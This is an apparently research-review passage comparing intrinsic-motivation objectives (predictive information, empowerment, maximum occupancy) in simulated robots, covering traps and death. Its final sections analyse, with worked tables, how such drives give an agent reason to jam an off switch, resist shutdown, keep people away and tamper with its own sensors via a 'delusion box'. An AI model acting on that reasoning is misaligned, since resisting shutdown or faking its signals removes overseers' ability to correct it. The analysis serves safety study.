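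The weight of the bonus should hardly matter during the search. The learning rule divides the difference between the two scores by the sum of their shortfalls from the best score so far. While the bonus is the only source of score, multiplying it by a constant doesn't change this ratio. A weight of 0.05 per cent should therefore affect the search about as much as one of 25 per cent. The weight matters later, when the reward for distance also contributes to the score.

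Higher walls make accidental crossings rarer, so the learner goes longer without a reward and the PI bonus saves more time. Adding a 0.2 m wall still made learning take four times as long with the bonus, compared with ten times as long without it.

The bonus also halved the learning time when there was no wall. The robot still had to leave the marked area to get any reward, so PI must have helped it learn to travel even without a trap to escape.

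An experiment on ordinary walking helps narrow down the cause. Zahedi and colleagues put a different simulated hexapod, also with 12 motorized joints, on a flat plane without obstacles. Its reward was the distance between its start and end points, so even small changes to the controller affected it. This type of controller had already worked well in a similar task, and all six legs shared one set of 32 parameters.

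Adding a PI or entropy bonus had no noticeable effect on this task. Across 100 runs per setting, the average results and their spread were almost identical with and without a bonus. Learning settled within 250 batches.

Both this task and self-rescue without a wall reward distance on level ground. PI sped up learning only where the reward was zero near the start and the controller had no built-in structure. Because the two experiments differ in both respects, they can't show which mattered more. PI seems to help a learner that has little other guidance, whether or not a trap is the reason for that lack.

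### Plain entropy works about as well

Zahedi and colleagues repeated the self-rescue task with the entropy of the joint angles as the bonus instead of PI, and found no significant difference. If the robots had escaped because they found predictable patterns of movement, PI should have helped more than entropy, which doesn't depend on predictability. A simpler explanation is that varied leg movements were enough to get the robots over the wall.

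Zahedi and colleagues still give predictability some credit, arguing that the robot's body and the arena make its readings uncertain, so maximizing PI can find regularities for the learner to exploit. But this argument is not evidence that regularity helped the robot escape.

An experimenter could separate the effects of the two bonuses by adding a source of useless variety, such as a floor that shakes the robot's legs at random. The entropy bonus might then favour a robot that lies still and lets the floor move it. Random shaking has no PI, so the PI bonus would still favour a robot that moves itself.

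### Faster learning without a better result

In the long run, robots with either bonus did no better than robots without one, and some did worse. If the experiment had ended at the first successful escapes, it would have shown only the benefit. Zahedi and colleagues found most of the problems in final performance, and they mention an earlier study of a similar task that did not look at it.

The task reward increases with distance, while the bonus increases with joint movement, wherever the robot is. PI and entropy were both higher while the robots were exploring than when they were exploiting what they had learned. The controllers best at escaping and moving away therefore had less PI than earlier controllers, so maximizing PI alone would not have led a robot to replace the earlier ones with the later ones.

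Without the task reward, a robot might still have climbed out by accident. Zahedi and colleagues always included that reward, so their experiment can't show how often this would happen. The reward favored getting the robot out, and PI helped the learner find a way sooner.

They suggest reducing the weight of the bonus over time, which should remove the conflict once the robot has learned the task. They originally decided against this because a drive that fades to nothing doesn't fit the idea of open-ended learning. A fading bonus also wouldn't help a robot that fell into a new trap later.

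### An armband that turns back at walls

The robots that Martius and colleagues tested had no task reward. One of them, the Armband, is a simulated ring of segments with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints. Each joint has its own motor, position sensor and single-neuron controller that maximizes TiPI. The controllers don't exchange signals, so they influence each other only through the robot's body. The motors are too weak to hold the ring in a round shape against gravity, so it can't simply roll like a wheel.

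When Martius and colleagues set the biases to zero and held the feedback strength constant, the robot hardly travelled, whatever strength they chose. When they let the TiPI rule change the biases quickly enough, the joints began to work together and the robot moved across the floor in an arbitrary direction.

In one 40-second recording, the robot moved left into a wall, reversed, climbed over an obstacle, hit another wall and reversed again. Martius and colleagues saw the reversals mainly when the motors were weak and the ring sagged, so they conclude that the robot did not just bounce off the walls. The robot stopped when they switched off the adaptation, which froze the controllers' parameters, and started moving again when they switched it back on.

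The Armband therefore gets away from a wall by continually changing its parameters, much as the single neuron left its well. Martius and colleagues report that oscillating biases also helped chains of wheeled robots get out of dead ends, though they give no figures.

The Armband can get unstuck without look-ahead, but turning back at a wall doesn't help it get past. In the recording, it went back and forth between two walls. It climbed the obstacle when its movement carried it over, and its joint sensors could not detect which side it was on afterward.

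### A humanoid in a narrow pit

Martius and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid with 17 joints. A single controller read all the joint angles and drove all the motors to maximize TiPI. They placed the robot on flat ground, in a narrow pit, on a high bar that its hands could slide along, and on a bungee-like spring attached to its upper body.

Each run lasted 40 simulated minutes and started from the same controller, which had developed on the bungee. The simulation had no added noise, so Martius and colleagues instead varied the starting posture, with the robot either upright or leaning forward by 0.5 or 5 degrees.

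Martius and colleagues recorded the controller's connection strengths every second and grouped the 12 runs by similarity. Runs in the same setting were grouped together whatever the starting posture. The pit runs were the most distinct, and they think this is plausible because the pit restricts the robot's movement most. The runs on the bar formed a second clear group. The controllers for the ground and the bungee were more alike, although the robot's movements there looked quite different.

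The drive kept the robot active in the pit and produced movements suited to it. In the caption to their video of the pit, Martius and colleagues describe the robot falling in and behaving differently there than in the other settings. They don't report, in the caption or the paper, that it climbed out.

The grouping suggests that the robot spent most of the 40 minutes inside. If it had climbed out early, its controller would have had time to become more like the ones from flat ground. But the paper does not discuss whether the robot could have climbed out, so if it never left, that is only weak evidence about the drive.

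Martius and colleagues also measured how varied the robot's movements were by counting how many independent patterns accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its joint angles. They needed only a few patterns for short periods, but more for longer ones because the robot kept changing what it did. They needed fewer when the adaptation was off. They measured this with the robot on the bungee, where its limbs move freely, so the results can't show how varied its movements stayed in the pit.

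### How little a pit may cost

A robot in a pit can have high PI as long as its joints can still move. If two joints move in a regular cycle with 16 different combined readings, each reading determines the next, so their one-step PI is 4 bits. If the pit halves the number of readings in the cycle, PI falls to 3 bits, and getting out would raise it by only 1 bit. A low wall some distance from the robot wouldn't restrict its joints, so the same movements would have the same PI inside and outside the wall.

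TiPI may fall even less than that. Suppose the pit squeezes a joint so that it moves only half as far as its neuron's output specifies. In the single-neuron model, this halves $V$, the effect of the action on the reading. A neuron with a feedback strength of $C = 1.2$ then settles at zero, and the joint stops.

At zero, nothing opposes the term in the TiPI rule that strengthens the feedback, so $C$ rises. By the time it reaches 2.4, it has made up for the weaker response, and the neuron switches between two stable states as it did before. The joint moves half as far as in the open, but its TiPI is the same. (If the joint were completely jammed, the rule couldn't help, as with the neuron's disconnected motor.)

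This indifference to confinement comes partly from the choice of sensors. The hexapod's bonus and the humanoid's drive used only joint angles. A position sensor could yield at most 2 bits of PI in a pit covering four patches of floor, compared with 8.6 bits in the wheeled robots' arena. Empowerment depends on the sensors in the same way.

### Traps with no way back

The hexapod started every attempt inside the arena, and the humanoid started its pit runs in the pit, so neither experiment could test whether a robot avoids getting trapped. The hexapod's trap was also reversible, because the robot could climb out and got a fresh start every 25 seconds.

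No published experiment appears to have tested an agent that maximizes predictive information (PI) in a world with irreversible states. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* notes that researchers have so far implemented PI maximization for agents without memory. Such an agent acts only on its current readings, so after falling into a pit it can't compare the pit with the floor it came from.

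A small change to the hexapod experiment would provide a test. An experimenter could remove the task reward, start each robot outside the arena and add a wall that robots can cross only inward. They could then count how many robots end up inside the arena when they maximize PI, when they maximize entropy and when their controllers are frozen.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a proposal and the closest recent work, argues that any reward based on information can leave an agent stuck on one activity. For example, an empowerment maximizer might keep flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and responds at once. A confined robot that already gets a high score from moving its joints is in a similar situation.

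According to the paper, this problem probably can't be solved within the agent, so the paper proposes changing the environment. Every action would use energy, and when energy ran low, the motors would become noisy or some actions would stop working. An empowerment maximizer would then have a reason to leave the switch and recharge. Other agents could also disturb it by competing for the switch, although the agents might instead divide up the switches and each stay at its own.

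If the charger were outside the pit, this scheme would affect the versions of PI differently. Noisy motors make readings less predictable, which lowers long-run PI, so an agent that learned from whole episodes could learn to leave the pit in time. But the amount of noise cancels out of TiPI with a two-step window, so the score of a robot that maximized it would begin to fall only when the motors responded less to its commands.

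## Worlds in which the agent can die

A robot in a pit can still sense and move, but some simulations include a state, called death, in which nothing the agent does has any effect. Agents that maximize empowerment or a related quantity stay alive in these worlds even though dying carries no penalty. Whether an agent that maximizes predictive information (PI) would also stay alive depends on how far ahead it looks and on what its sensors would register after death.

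### A block world with lava

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) puts an agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the computer game Minecraft. On each turn the agent takes one of 12 actions. It can step in any of four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of six, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It carries at most one block and can climb one block per step. The agent falls if nothing is beneath it, but earth blocks stay in place in mid-air.

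The agent maximizes 15-step empowerment. The world is deterministic, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of end states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues counted only the agent's final location, so maximizing empowerment here means maximizing mobility. There are $12^{15}$, or about 15 quadrillion, sequences of 15 actions, which is too many to try. Instead, for each state that its next action could lead to, the agent tries 1,000 random sequences in an exact model of the world and counts the different locations where they end. It then takes the action with the highest count.

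An agent next to a lava block dies, after which its commands no longer move it. In the first test, a stream of lava divided the world and the agent started in the smaller part. It never touched the lava, and it usually picked up a block one step away from the lava, placed it over the middle of the stream and walked across.

The agent compares only the states one action away, so it built this bridge without planning to. Picking up a block raises the agent's empowerment because some of the action sequences that start from there place the block over the lava and end on the far side. Placing the block raises it again because many more sequences now reach the far side.

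In the second test, the lava started above ground in one corner and spread every five turns. It hardly affected the agent at first. Every action led to an estimated 55 to 65 reachable locations, so sampling noise could easily change which one came out on top. From about turn 10 the counts fell, because the lava was cutting more and more sequences short. Most agents then put a block on top of the lava level and stood on it as an island. Others dug a cave, closed the roof and excavated tunnels, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials. (With so few trials, the true death rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.)

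When the agent dies, its measured influence falls to zero. A dead agent can't move, so all 1,000 sequences end in the same place, and its score is the logarithm of one, which is zero. An agent that can still move has a higher score, so it avoids any action that would kill it immediately, provided a higher-scoring action is available. Possible later deaths can also lower the score, because a sequence that runs into lava can't reach anything beyond it. Salge and colleagues note that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive, but would have given it no reason to improve its mobility by digging tunnels.

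With this method, a location next to the lava counts as reachable even though the agent would be dead there. Something similar happened in a world without lava, where Salge and colleagues tested an agent that couldn't climb. The agent couldn't get out once it had dug down, and it usually stayed on the surface. But its empowerment included the places it could reach by digging, so part of its score came from a trap it usually avoided. The agent that waited beside a one-way door benefited from the door in the same way. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return.

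### Where empowerment fails as a survival drive

An agent that compares only its next states can get stuck where every action would lower its empowerment, even if a much better place is a few steps further on. In the lava world, noise from random sampling sometimes moved the agent on. The cave diggers had very low empowerment just after dropping into their holes, and recovered only once they had dug tunnels. With exact counts instead of random sampling, they might never have gone down.

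The horizon also limits the drive. The agents did little about the spreading lava until it came close, and they survived because they still had time to build a shelter. A hazard that required much longer preparation could have killed them. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, since the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With a fixed number of samples, the computation grows only linearly, but the estimate gets worse. If only one sequence in 10,000 leads to a certain location, 1,000 random sequences miss it about 90 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore overlook its only way out of danger if few sequences lead there.

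If the horizon is too short, empowerment can be zero even when the agent has influence. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent makes two yes-or-no choices and its sensor then shows whether they differed. If the agent doesn't remember its first choice, its one-step empowerment is zero at both steps, as it would be if the agent were dead, but its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

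Maximizing empowerment can also lead an agent to take dangerous gambles, because death scores zero and a poor life scores only slightly more. Suppose two agents compete for a single source of food. If they share it, each has 1 bit of empowerment. If they fight, the winner has 3 bits and the loser dies. With even odds, fighting gives an expected 1.5 bits, so an agent that maximizes expected empowerment fights. If food becomes so scarce that sharing leaves only 0.3 bits, the agent will fight at any odds better than one in ten. A designer could rule out such a fight with a large enough explicit penalty for death, but empowerment alone provides no such penalty because it never falls below zero.

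An agent may also spend its life on something easy to control, like the switch with many settings. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* adds that a robot with a notebook might learn to fill it with random symbols, since each symbol is a free choice that remains readable on the page. Two agents could do equally well by exchanging arbitrary messages with predictable replies. These activities are harmless in themselves, but an agent that needs food could continue them until it was too late to find any, if its horizon ended before its energy ran out.

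### Seeking varied actions and states

Empowerment rewards having options, whether or not the agent uses them. The maximum occupancy principle, the drive behind the "dancing" pole, rewards an agent for using them in as many ways as possible. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state $s$ as

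$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t) + \beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The first entropy measures the variety of the agent's choices, and the second measures the variety of the next states that can follow a given action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the distant future matters.

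Death in this model is an absorbing state, where the only action is to stay and the only next state is the same one. Both entropies are therefore zero forever, and so is the value. A living agent that still has choices has a positive value, so it avoids dying to keep moving.

How reliably the agent avoids death depends on $\gamma$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that in a deterministic world with $\beta = 0$, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')/\alpha}$, where $s'$ is the state it leads to. A fatal action has a weight of $e^0 = 1$, so its probability is never zero. Suppose an agent moves freely among four states, and one of them also offers a fatal action. The agent takes this action about once in a million visits to that state with $\gamma = 0.9$, and about once in 17 with $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent that maximizes long-run PI would have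 to avoid this action entirely, as with the door to the silent room.

### Three drives in the same two worlds

Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, tested these three drives in a cart-pole world and a grid world. The agents could observe the complete state of both worlds. The empowerment and free energy agents settled into a small set of states and actions, while the maximum occupancy agent kept varying its behaviour. The empowerment agent preferred unstable equilibria, such as the upright pole.

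Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a comparison of this kind in more detail. Their grid world has four rooms of five by five squares, each with food in one corner. An agent stores up to 100 units of energy, uses one per step and dies when it has none left. An agent that maximizes five-step empowerment prefers the middle of a room, where it can reach the most squares, and goes to the food when its energy is low, alternating between the two places indefinitely. The food is only two diagonal steps from the middle, so a five-step horizon leaves enough time to get there. If the food were ten steps away, the agent would start toward it too late.

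The maximum occupancy agent roams through all four rooms, but when its energy is low it walks straight to the food. An agent that moves at random dies early. But survival in this world doesn't require much precision. An agent rewarded for staying alive lasts as long as the maximum occupancy agent even when it chooses 45 per cent of its moves at random.

An agent balancing a pole on a cart dies if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of the track. The empowerment and free energy agents avoid large angles, while the maximum occupancy agent "dances", because safety benefits it only by letting it keep moving.

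The free energy agent avoids death for a less interesting reason, which is that it tries to make the states it visits match a target distribution the designer supplies. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in a predictable world with discounting, their version is equivalent to an agent that receives a reward of 1 in every living state and 0 in death. The reliance on a target supplied by the designer is also the difficulty in the dark-room debate.

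Kiefer disputes part of this comparison. He argues that an agent that can see everything has no uncertainty to reduce, so one of the main parts of the free energy drive has no effect. He also argues that a fuller version of the theory would maximize the variety of the agent's policies rather than settle on one. *Extending the Maximal Occupancy Principle in partially observable scenarios* (2026) addresses the first point with maximum occupancy agents that have to infer hidden parts of a grid world, and compares them with reward-seeking, free energy and empowerment agents.

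In another of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' tests, the maximum occupancy agent is a mouse that shares a small arena with a cat. The mouse often lures the cat around an obstacle, which leaves the food unguarded. It runs from the cat when it has plenty of energy, but risks being caught to reach the food when it is close to starvation. Taking that risk is sensible when the mouse would otherwise starve, and it shows that a drive for future variety doesn't always favour caution.

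### Silent and disordered death

When an agent dies in these simulations, it stays in one state and nothing more happens. Kiefer objects that physical death is the opposite. A living thing maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings and keeps its internal state within narrow limits. When it dies, the boundary breaks down and its matter drifts toward thermal equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. Kiefer argues that an agent that seeks entropy should therefore find death attractive, unless its design already distinguishes the agent from the rest of the world.

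In the four-state example, let $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and suppose that after death the state of the world jumps at random among eight possibilities. The living agent gets 2 bits per step from its free choice of action, while the dead agent gets 3 bits per step from the random jumps, even though it has no choices left. Looking further ahead doesn't make death less attractive, because death yields 1 more bit than living at every future step.

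The table compares the drives in four conditions. The values for PI and maximum occupancy are the most the agent can get per step in the long run, before discounting.

| Condition | Empowerment (bits) | Occupancy, $\beta=0$ (bits) | Occupancy, $\beta=1$ (bits) | One-step PI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement among four states | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Silent death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disordered death, eight random readings | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
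| Fixed cycle of eight readings, no control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

(The living agent gets its 2 bits of PI from a fixed tour and its 2 bits of occupancy from random moves.)

One reply is that the objection doesn't apply if $\beta = 0$, because the drive then counts only the agent's own choices, and a dead agent makes none. Kiefer notes that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used this setting in most of their experiments. He also concedes in the published version of his paper, though not in the preprint, that death lowers the entropy the agent itself causes. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents with a positive $\beta$.

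Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested such agents in noisy surroundings before Kiefer wrote. In one version of the grid world, every move in one room led to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time there, but agents with a high enough $\gamma$ stayed away, because they couldn't reliably get food in the noise. In the cart task, a preference for a noisy half of the track could shorten the agent's life considerably.

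These results don't answer Kiefer's objection, because in all of them the agent's observations stopped varying when it died. Looking ahead helped the agent in the noisy room because the noise could lead to starvation, which ended that variety. If the noise were the final state, looking ahead would make it more attractive.

An agent that maximizes this sum with a positive $\beta$ could favour its own death if enough disorder followed. An experiment with a pet suggests that the problem is real. The agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving animal, whose position counted as part of the state. It left the fence open about half the time with $\beta = 0$, but almost all the time with $\beta = 1$, when it gave up some variety in its own actions to increase the pet's. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism.

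Even with $\beta = 0$, the agent avoids death only because the programmer takes away its actions when it dies. The entropy of actions measures how random the agent's choices are, whether or not they have any effect. In open space, the agent in the grid world has nine actions. If it still had nine actions after death, all without effect, it could choose among them at random and collect $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits per step, as much as when it was alive. Kiefer makes the related point that the constraint keeping such agents alive lies in how the model divides the world into actions and states.

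Empowerment doesn't depend on this choice, because commands that have no effect carry no information to the sensors. The dead agent in the lava world could still issue commands, but its empowerment was zero. A negative $\beta$ would move maximum occupancy closer to empowerment by penalizing disorder. With $\beta = -1$, the disordered death in the example scores −3 bits per step, worse than the silent one. Kiefer regards a negative $\beta$ as a departure from the spirit of the principle.

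### Predictive information in a mortal agent

The agent cannot die in any of the PI experiments by Zahedi, Martius, Scheunemann and their colleagues. Their simulated robots could keep moving or start again, and people picked Stumpy up when it fell. The comparisons of empowerment, free energy and maximum occupancy didn't include PI. We therefore have to infer from the definitions how a PI maximizer that can die would behave.

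Death has zero PI whether it is silent or disordered, just as the silent and noise rooms do. An agent that knows its world and maximizes long-run PI therefore avoids both kinds of death if it can maintain a life that is both varied and regular. Kiefer's objection doesn't apply to this agent, because PI subtracts all the unpredictability that disorder adds.

But an agent that survives without moving also has zero PI. Some of the agents that escaped the lava ended up on an island one block wide and did nothing there. If such an agent sensed only its location and maximized PI, it would have no reason to prefer the island to the lava. Its empowerment on the island would still be positive, because it could choose between staying and stepping off.

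Physical death usually destroys the sensors, so the designer also has to decide what happens to the score when they stop working. If the record continues with a constant blank reading, death lowers long-run PI to zero. If the score covers only the readings from the agent's lifetime, a short, eventful life can score as well as a long one, and dying carries no penalty.

An agent driven by time-local PI (TiPI) can't foresee either kind of death, because its window is too short. The single neuron also had no warning before its motor disconnected. Scoring plans by their PI lets an agent look ahead, but it can favour plans that risk death, such as going through the door that led to the silent room half the time. Even a plan with a 10 per cent chance of silent death would score about 0.47 bits if the readings showed whether the agent had died, while a safe plan whose readings the agent can already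 predict exactly would score zero.

A PI maximizer with perfect foresight can still end up in a condition that is permanent but regular, like the cycle room. For example, a satellite might sense only its orientation and turn itself with slightly imprecise thrusters. It maximizes PI by starting a steady tumble and never using the thrusters again, since firing them would only add uncertainty. If the fuel then leaks away, the satellite can never control its orientation again, but its PI stays at the maximum.

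## Whether an objective without goals can be a safe drive

"Safe" can mean safe for the agent itself or safe for others. A satellite that tumbles forever harms mainly itself, but a robot that works among people can harm them too. An agent is safe for itself if it stays out of pits, keeps its battery charged and doesn't end up somewhere it can't leave. It is safe for others if it doesn't endanger them and lets them correct it or switch it off. AI safety researchers call an agent that accepts such correction "corrigible".

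Avoiding traps protects an agent, but the same drive can make it less safe for others. Shutdown removes an agent's options just as a pit with no way out does, so the agent may try to avoid shutdown too.

### Survival without a list of penalties

A designer who relies on penalties has to think of each danger in advance. A robot with a penalty for falling off tables but none for an empty battery may avoid the edge and still let its battery run out. An empowerment maximizer doesn't need a separate penalty for each danger, because anything that would permanently disable its motors lowers its score, provided its model and horizon cover the danger.

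A robot that earns a reward for each unit of energy has a reason to collect energy without end. For an empowerment maximizer, the battery level is part of its state, like its position, and charging is worthwhile only if it opens up more options within the horizon.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* argues that a stake in their own survival could also make agents safer for others. An agent that has learned how damaging irreversible changes are should become cautious about drastic actions. Other agents can expand or limit its options, so it benefits in the long run from keeping those agents capable. Because it controls even its own body imperfectly, it may come to treat reliable partners as part of the self it maintains.

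The argument about caution applies only to changes that reduce the agent's own options. An agent could permanently lock a rival out of a room without losing any of its own options. In the earlier fight over food, maximizing expected empowerment even favoured risking death. The argument about partners holds only while the agent needs them.

The paper also cites a simulation in which two agents each had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. An agent didn't help its partner when it could only observe the partner's condition. It helped only when its own drive included that condition, which suggests that designers have to build in care for others. The paper acknowledges that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. It argues that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, but that wouldn't make an agent motivated to persist any less likely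 to resist.

### Shutdown as a final state

Suppose the agent is about to enter the four-state room, where a person has an off switch. At each step, the person has a 10 per cent chance of pressing it. After shutdown, the agent's commands do nothing and its sensors show one blank reading forever. The agent passes the switch once, on its way in, and can jam it then.

With a working switch, one-step empowerment in the room is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. Over ten steps, the chance that the agent is still running is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, so ten-step empowerment is 0.70 bits. With a jammed switch, both values are 2 bits.

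| Drive | Switch works (bits) | Switch jammed (bits) | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment | 1.8 | 2 | Jam it |
| Ten-step empowerment | 0.70 | 2 | Jam it |
| Long-run PI, blank sensors after shutdown | 0 | 2 | Jam it |
| Long-run PI, sensors show a cycle of eight readings after shutdown | 3 | 2 | Leave it working |

Planning ahead kept the empowerment maximizer out of the silent room, but here it gives the agent a stronger reason to jam the off switch. A temporary shutdown is less of a threat, but only if the agent plans far enough ahead to include the time after the restart.

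If the agent had its own off switch, it would treat the switch like the one-way door, keeping the option and never using it, even if someone asked it to.

Whether an agent that maximizes long-run predictive information (PI) prefers shutdown depends on what its sensors record afterwards, as with death. If the motors stop but a camera keeps watching a regular machine, the agent may prefer shutdown, just as it preferred the cycle room. Either way, its preference doesn't depend on whether the person had a good reason to press the switch.

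An agent that maximizes time-local PI (TiPI) with a two-step window doesn't look far enough ahead to represent the off switch. It has no reason to jam the switch, but it also has no reason to keep it working or to stay still when someone wants it to stop. When someone stopped Stumpy by hand in the wok, the controller restarted the rotation. A lack of foresight is therefore not enough to make an agent corrigible, because a corrigible agent would have to respond to the person.

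Training can also lead an agent that can't foresee shutdown to resist it. Zahedi and colleagues' 2013 procedure scores whole episodes. If people sometimes switched the robot off early during training, those episodes would end in long blank records and score badly, so the procedure would favour controllers whose movements happened to keep the robot out of reach.

### Power as part of the drive

Arguments that advanced AI would seek power usually treat power as a means to other goals. Resources help an agent pursue almost any goal, and an agent that has been switched off can't pursue one at all. This reasoning might seem not to apply to an agent without goals.

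Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, derive power-seeking from the drive itself. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term that penalizes the gap between its current policy $\zeta$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and show that the same gap appears in an estimate of empowerment:

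$$\text{estimate} = I(\text{actions};\text{future}) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\Big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and the paper concludes from this that a universal AI maximizes empowerment.

This conclusion is stronger than the derivation supports. Closing the gap makes the estimate equal to the true mutual information, but that information can still be small, as it is for a prisoner who knows exactly how little control a cell allows.

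The paper's simpler argument is more convincing. If two regions offer the same immediate reward, an agent that values empowerment chooses the one where it has more control. This follows from the definition of empowerment and requires no reward. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show how strong this preference would be in a working system.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that if one of two agents fully controls a shared variable, the other has no control over it. They simulated a robot with a safety feature that shuts it down whenever a person comes too close. The shutdown reduces the robot's empowerment to zero, so maximizing empowerment gives the robot a reason to keep away from people.

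They also describe a computer game in which an empowerment-driven companion avoided the player's line of fire. Its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting a fatal arrow. The companion became less inclined to flee when the designers had it assume that the player would never kill it. A similar assumption could stop a robot from guarding against shutdown, but it would be false whenever someone intended to switch the robot off. A robot that predicted people's actions more accurately would again have a reason to guard against shutdown.

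PI doesn't reward control directly, but people can lower PI by making the agent's readings less predictable. Suppose a visitor to the four-state room has a 10 per cent chance at each step of knocking the agent into a random state. The highest PI and the one-step empowerment would then both drop from 2 bits to about 1.50. Locking the visitor out would restore the lost half bit of both.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that agents that each maximize their own empowerment may compete, dominate one another or stop communicating, though they might also learn to cooperate. It adds that maximizing each agent's empowerment separately doesn't automatically maximize what the group can do together.

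### Supplying one's own signal

An agent scored on its own readings may also raise its score by changing the readings. In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any reading with another.

They considered four idealized agents:

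- The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward. If it would otherwise average half the maximum, it does so by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- The goal-seeking agent uses the box to show itself the readings that count as success.
- The prediction-seeking agent replaces the world with a sequence it can easily predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It doesn't use the box consistently, because its own program can teach it nothing about the world outside.

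Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agents' code, which makes them mortal. The reward-seeking agent comes to act as if survival were its only aim, since an intact agent can give itself full reward forever. The prediction-seeking agent also tries to survive, but the real information it needs to avoid danger leads to prediction errors.

A constant signal would satisfy the prediction-seeking agent, but it has zero PI. A PI maximizer would program the box to cycle through every possible reading. For the two-wheeled robot with one joint controller, the cycle would cover 16 combinations of wheel speeds and yield the full 4 bits of PI, compared with the 1.66 bits the robot learned to produce by driving. The variety term changes what the agent puts into the box, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to leave the box alone.

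How far the result applies to PI depends on the version. An agent that scores plans gains no PI from a cycle whose starting point it knows. It would score higher with a box that draws one of eight readings at random and repeats it forever, which is worth 3 bits. For TiPI, the highest-scoring box would amplify small disturbances, like a microphone held too close to its loudspeaker. But an agent driven by TiPI can't plan to use a device it has never tried. None of the robots in the PI experiments had an action for altering their sensors, so the experiments couldn't reveal the problem.

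Empowerment has a similar weakness. If an agent can write any of eight readings into its own sensors, it has 3 bits of empowerment whether it is in the open room or a locked cell. The ability counts even if the agent never uses it. As long as the agent keeps this ability, empowerment gives it no reason to prefer the room to the cell.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes scoring an agent on its model of the world instead of its raw readings. An agent that knew its delusion box was producing the signal would gain nothing from that signal. The method requires an accurate model, though the paper argues that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway, such as drying one's hair with a pistol. A model-based version of predictive information would still favour the cycle room, because the regular pattern there is real.

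### Protecting other people's options

Neither PI nor empowerment measures what people can do, or damage the agent doesn't sense. A robot that measures only its wheel speeds can back over a vase without changing either score, provided its wheels keep turning normally. It can also trap someone in a room by parking across the doorway.

Salge and Polani propose that a robot should consider two quantities besides its own empowerment. Human empowerment is the capacity from a person's actions to that person's sensors. Transfer empowerment is the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. They offer the three quantities as rough counterparts of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself.

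In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but can't hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so the person can pass. In the game, a companion with a combined drive first saves itself, then kills the enemy threatening the player, and finally deals with its own attacker. Transfer empowerment gives a robot a reason to stay where a person can affect it, including at the edge of the shutdown zone.

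Whether the agent leaves an off switch working then depends on the weights and the horizon. In the example above, a working switch gives the person 1 bit of influence over the agent. It reduces the agent's one-step empowerment by 0.2 bits and its ten-step empowerment by 1.30 bits. If the designer adds the agent's empowerment to transfer empowerment with equal weights, the agent keeps the switch at the one-step horizon and jams it at the ten-step horizon.

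Salge and Polani don't offer their scheme as a complete ethics for robots. The scheme requires the robot to recognize people and model what they can sense and do. With a short horizon, every restriction looks harmful, even one people accept for later benefit, such as an environmental law. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to a narrower problem, where a short horizon matters less. Its robot moves to keep nearby people empowered, which discourages it from crowding or blocking them.

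Helping one person can still harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on five-by-five grids. They compared an assistant trained to raise the user's empowerment with one trained to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its influence over its own future was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts.

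| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses, empowerment objective | Bystander loses, inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
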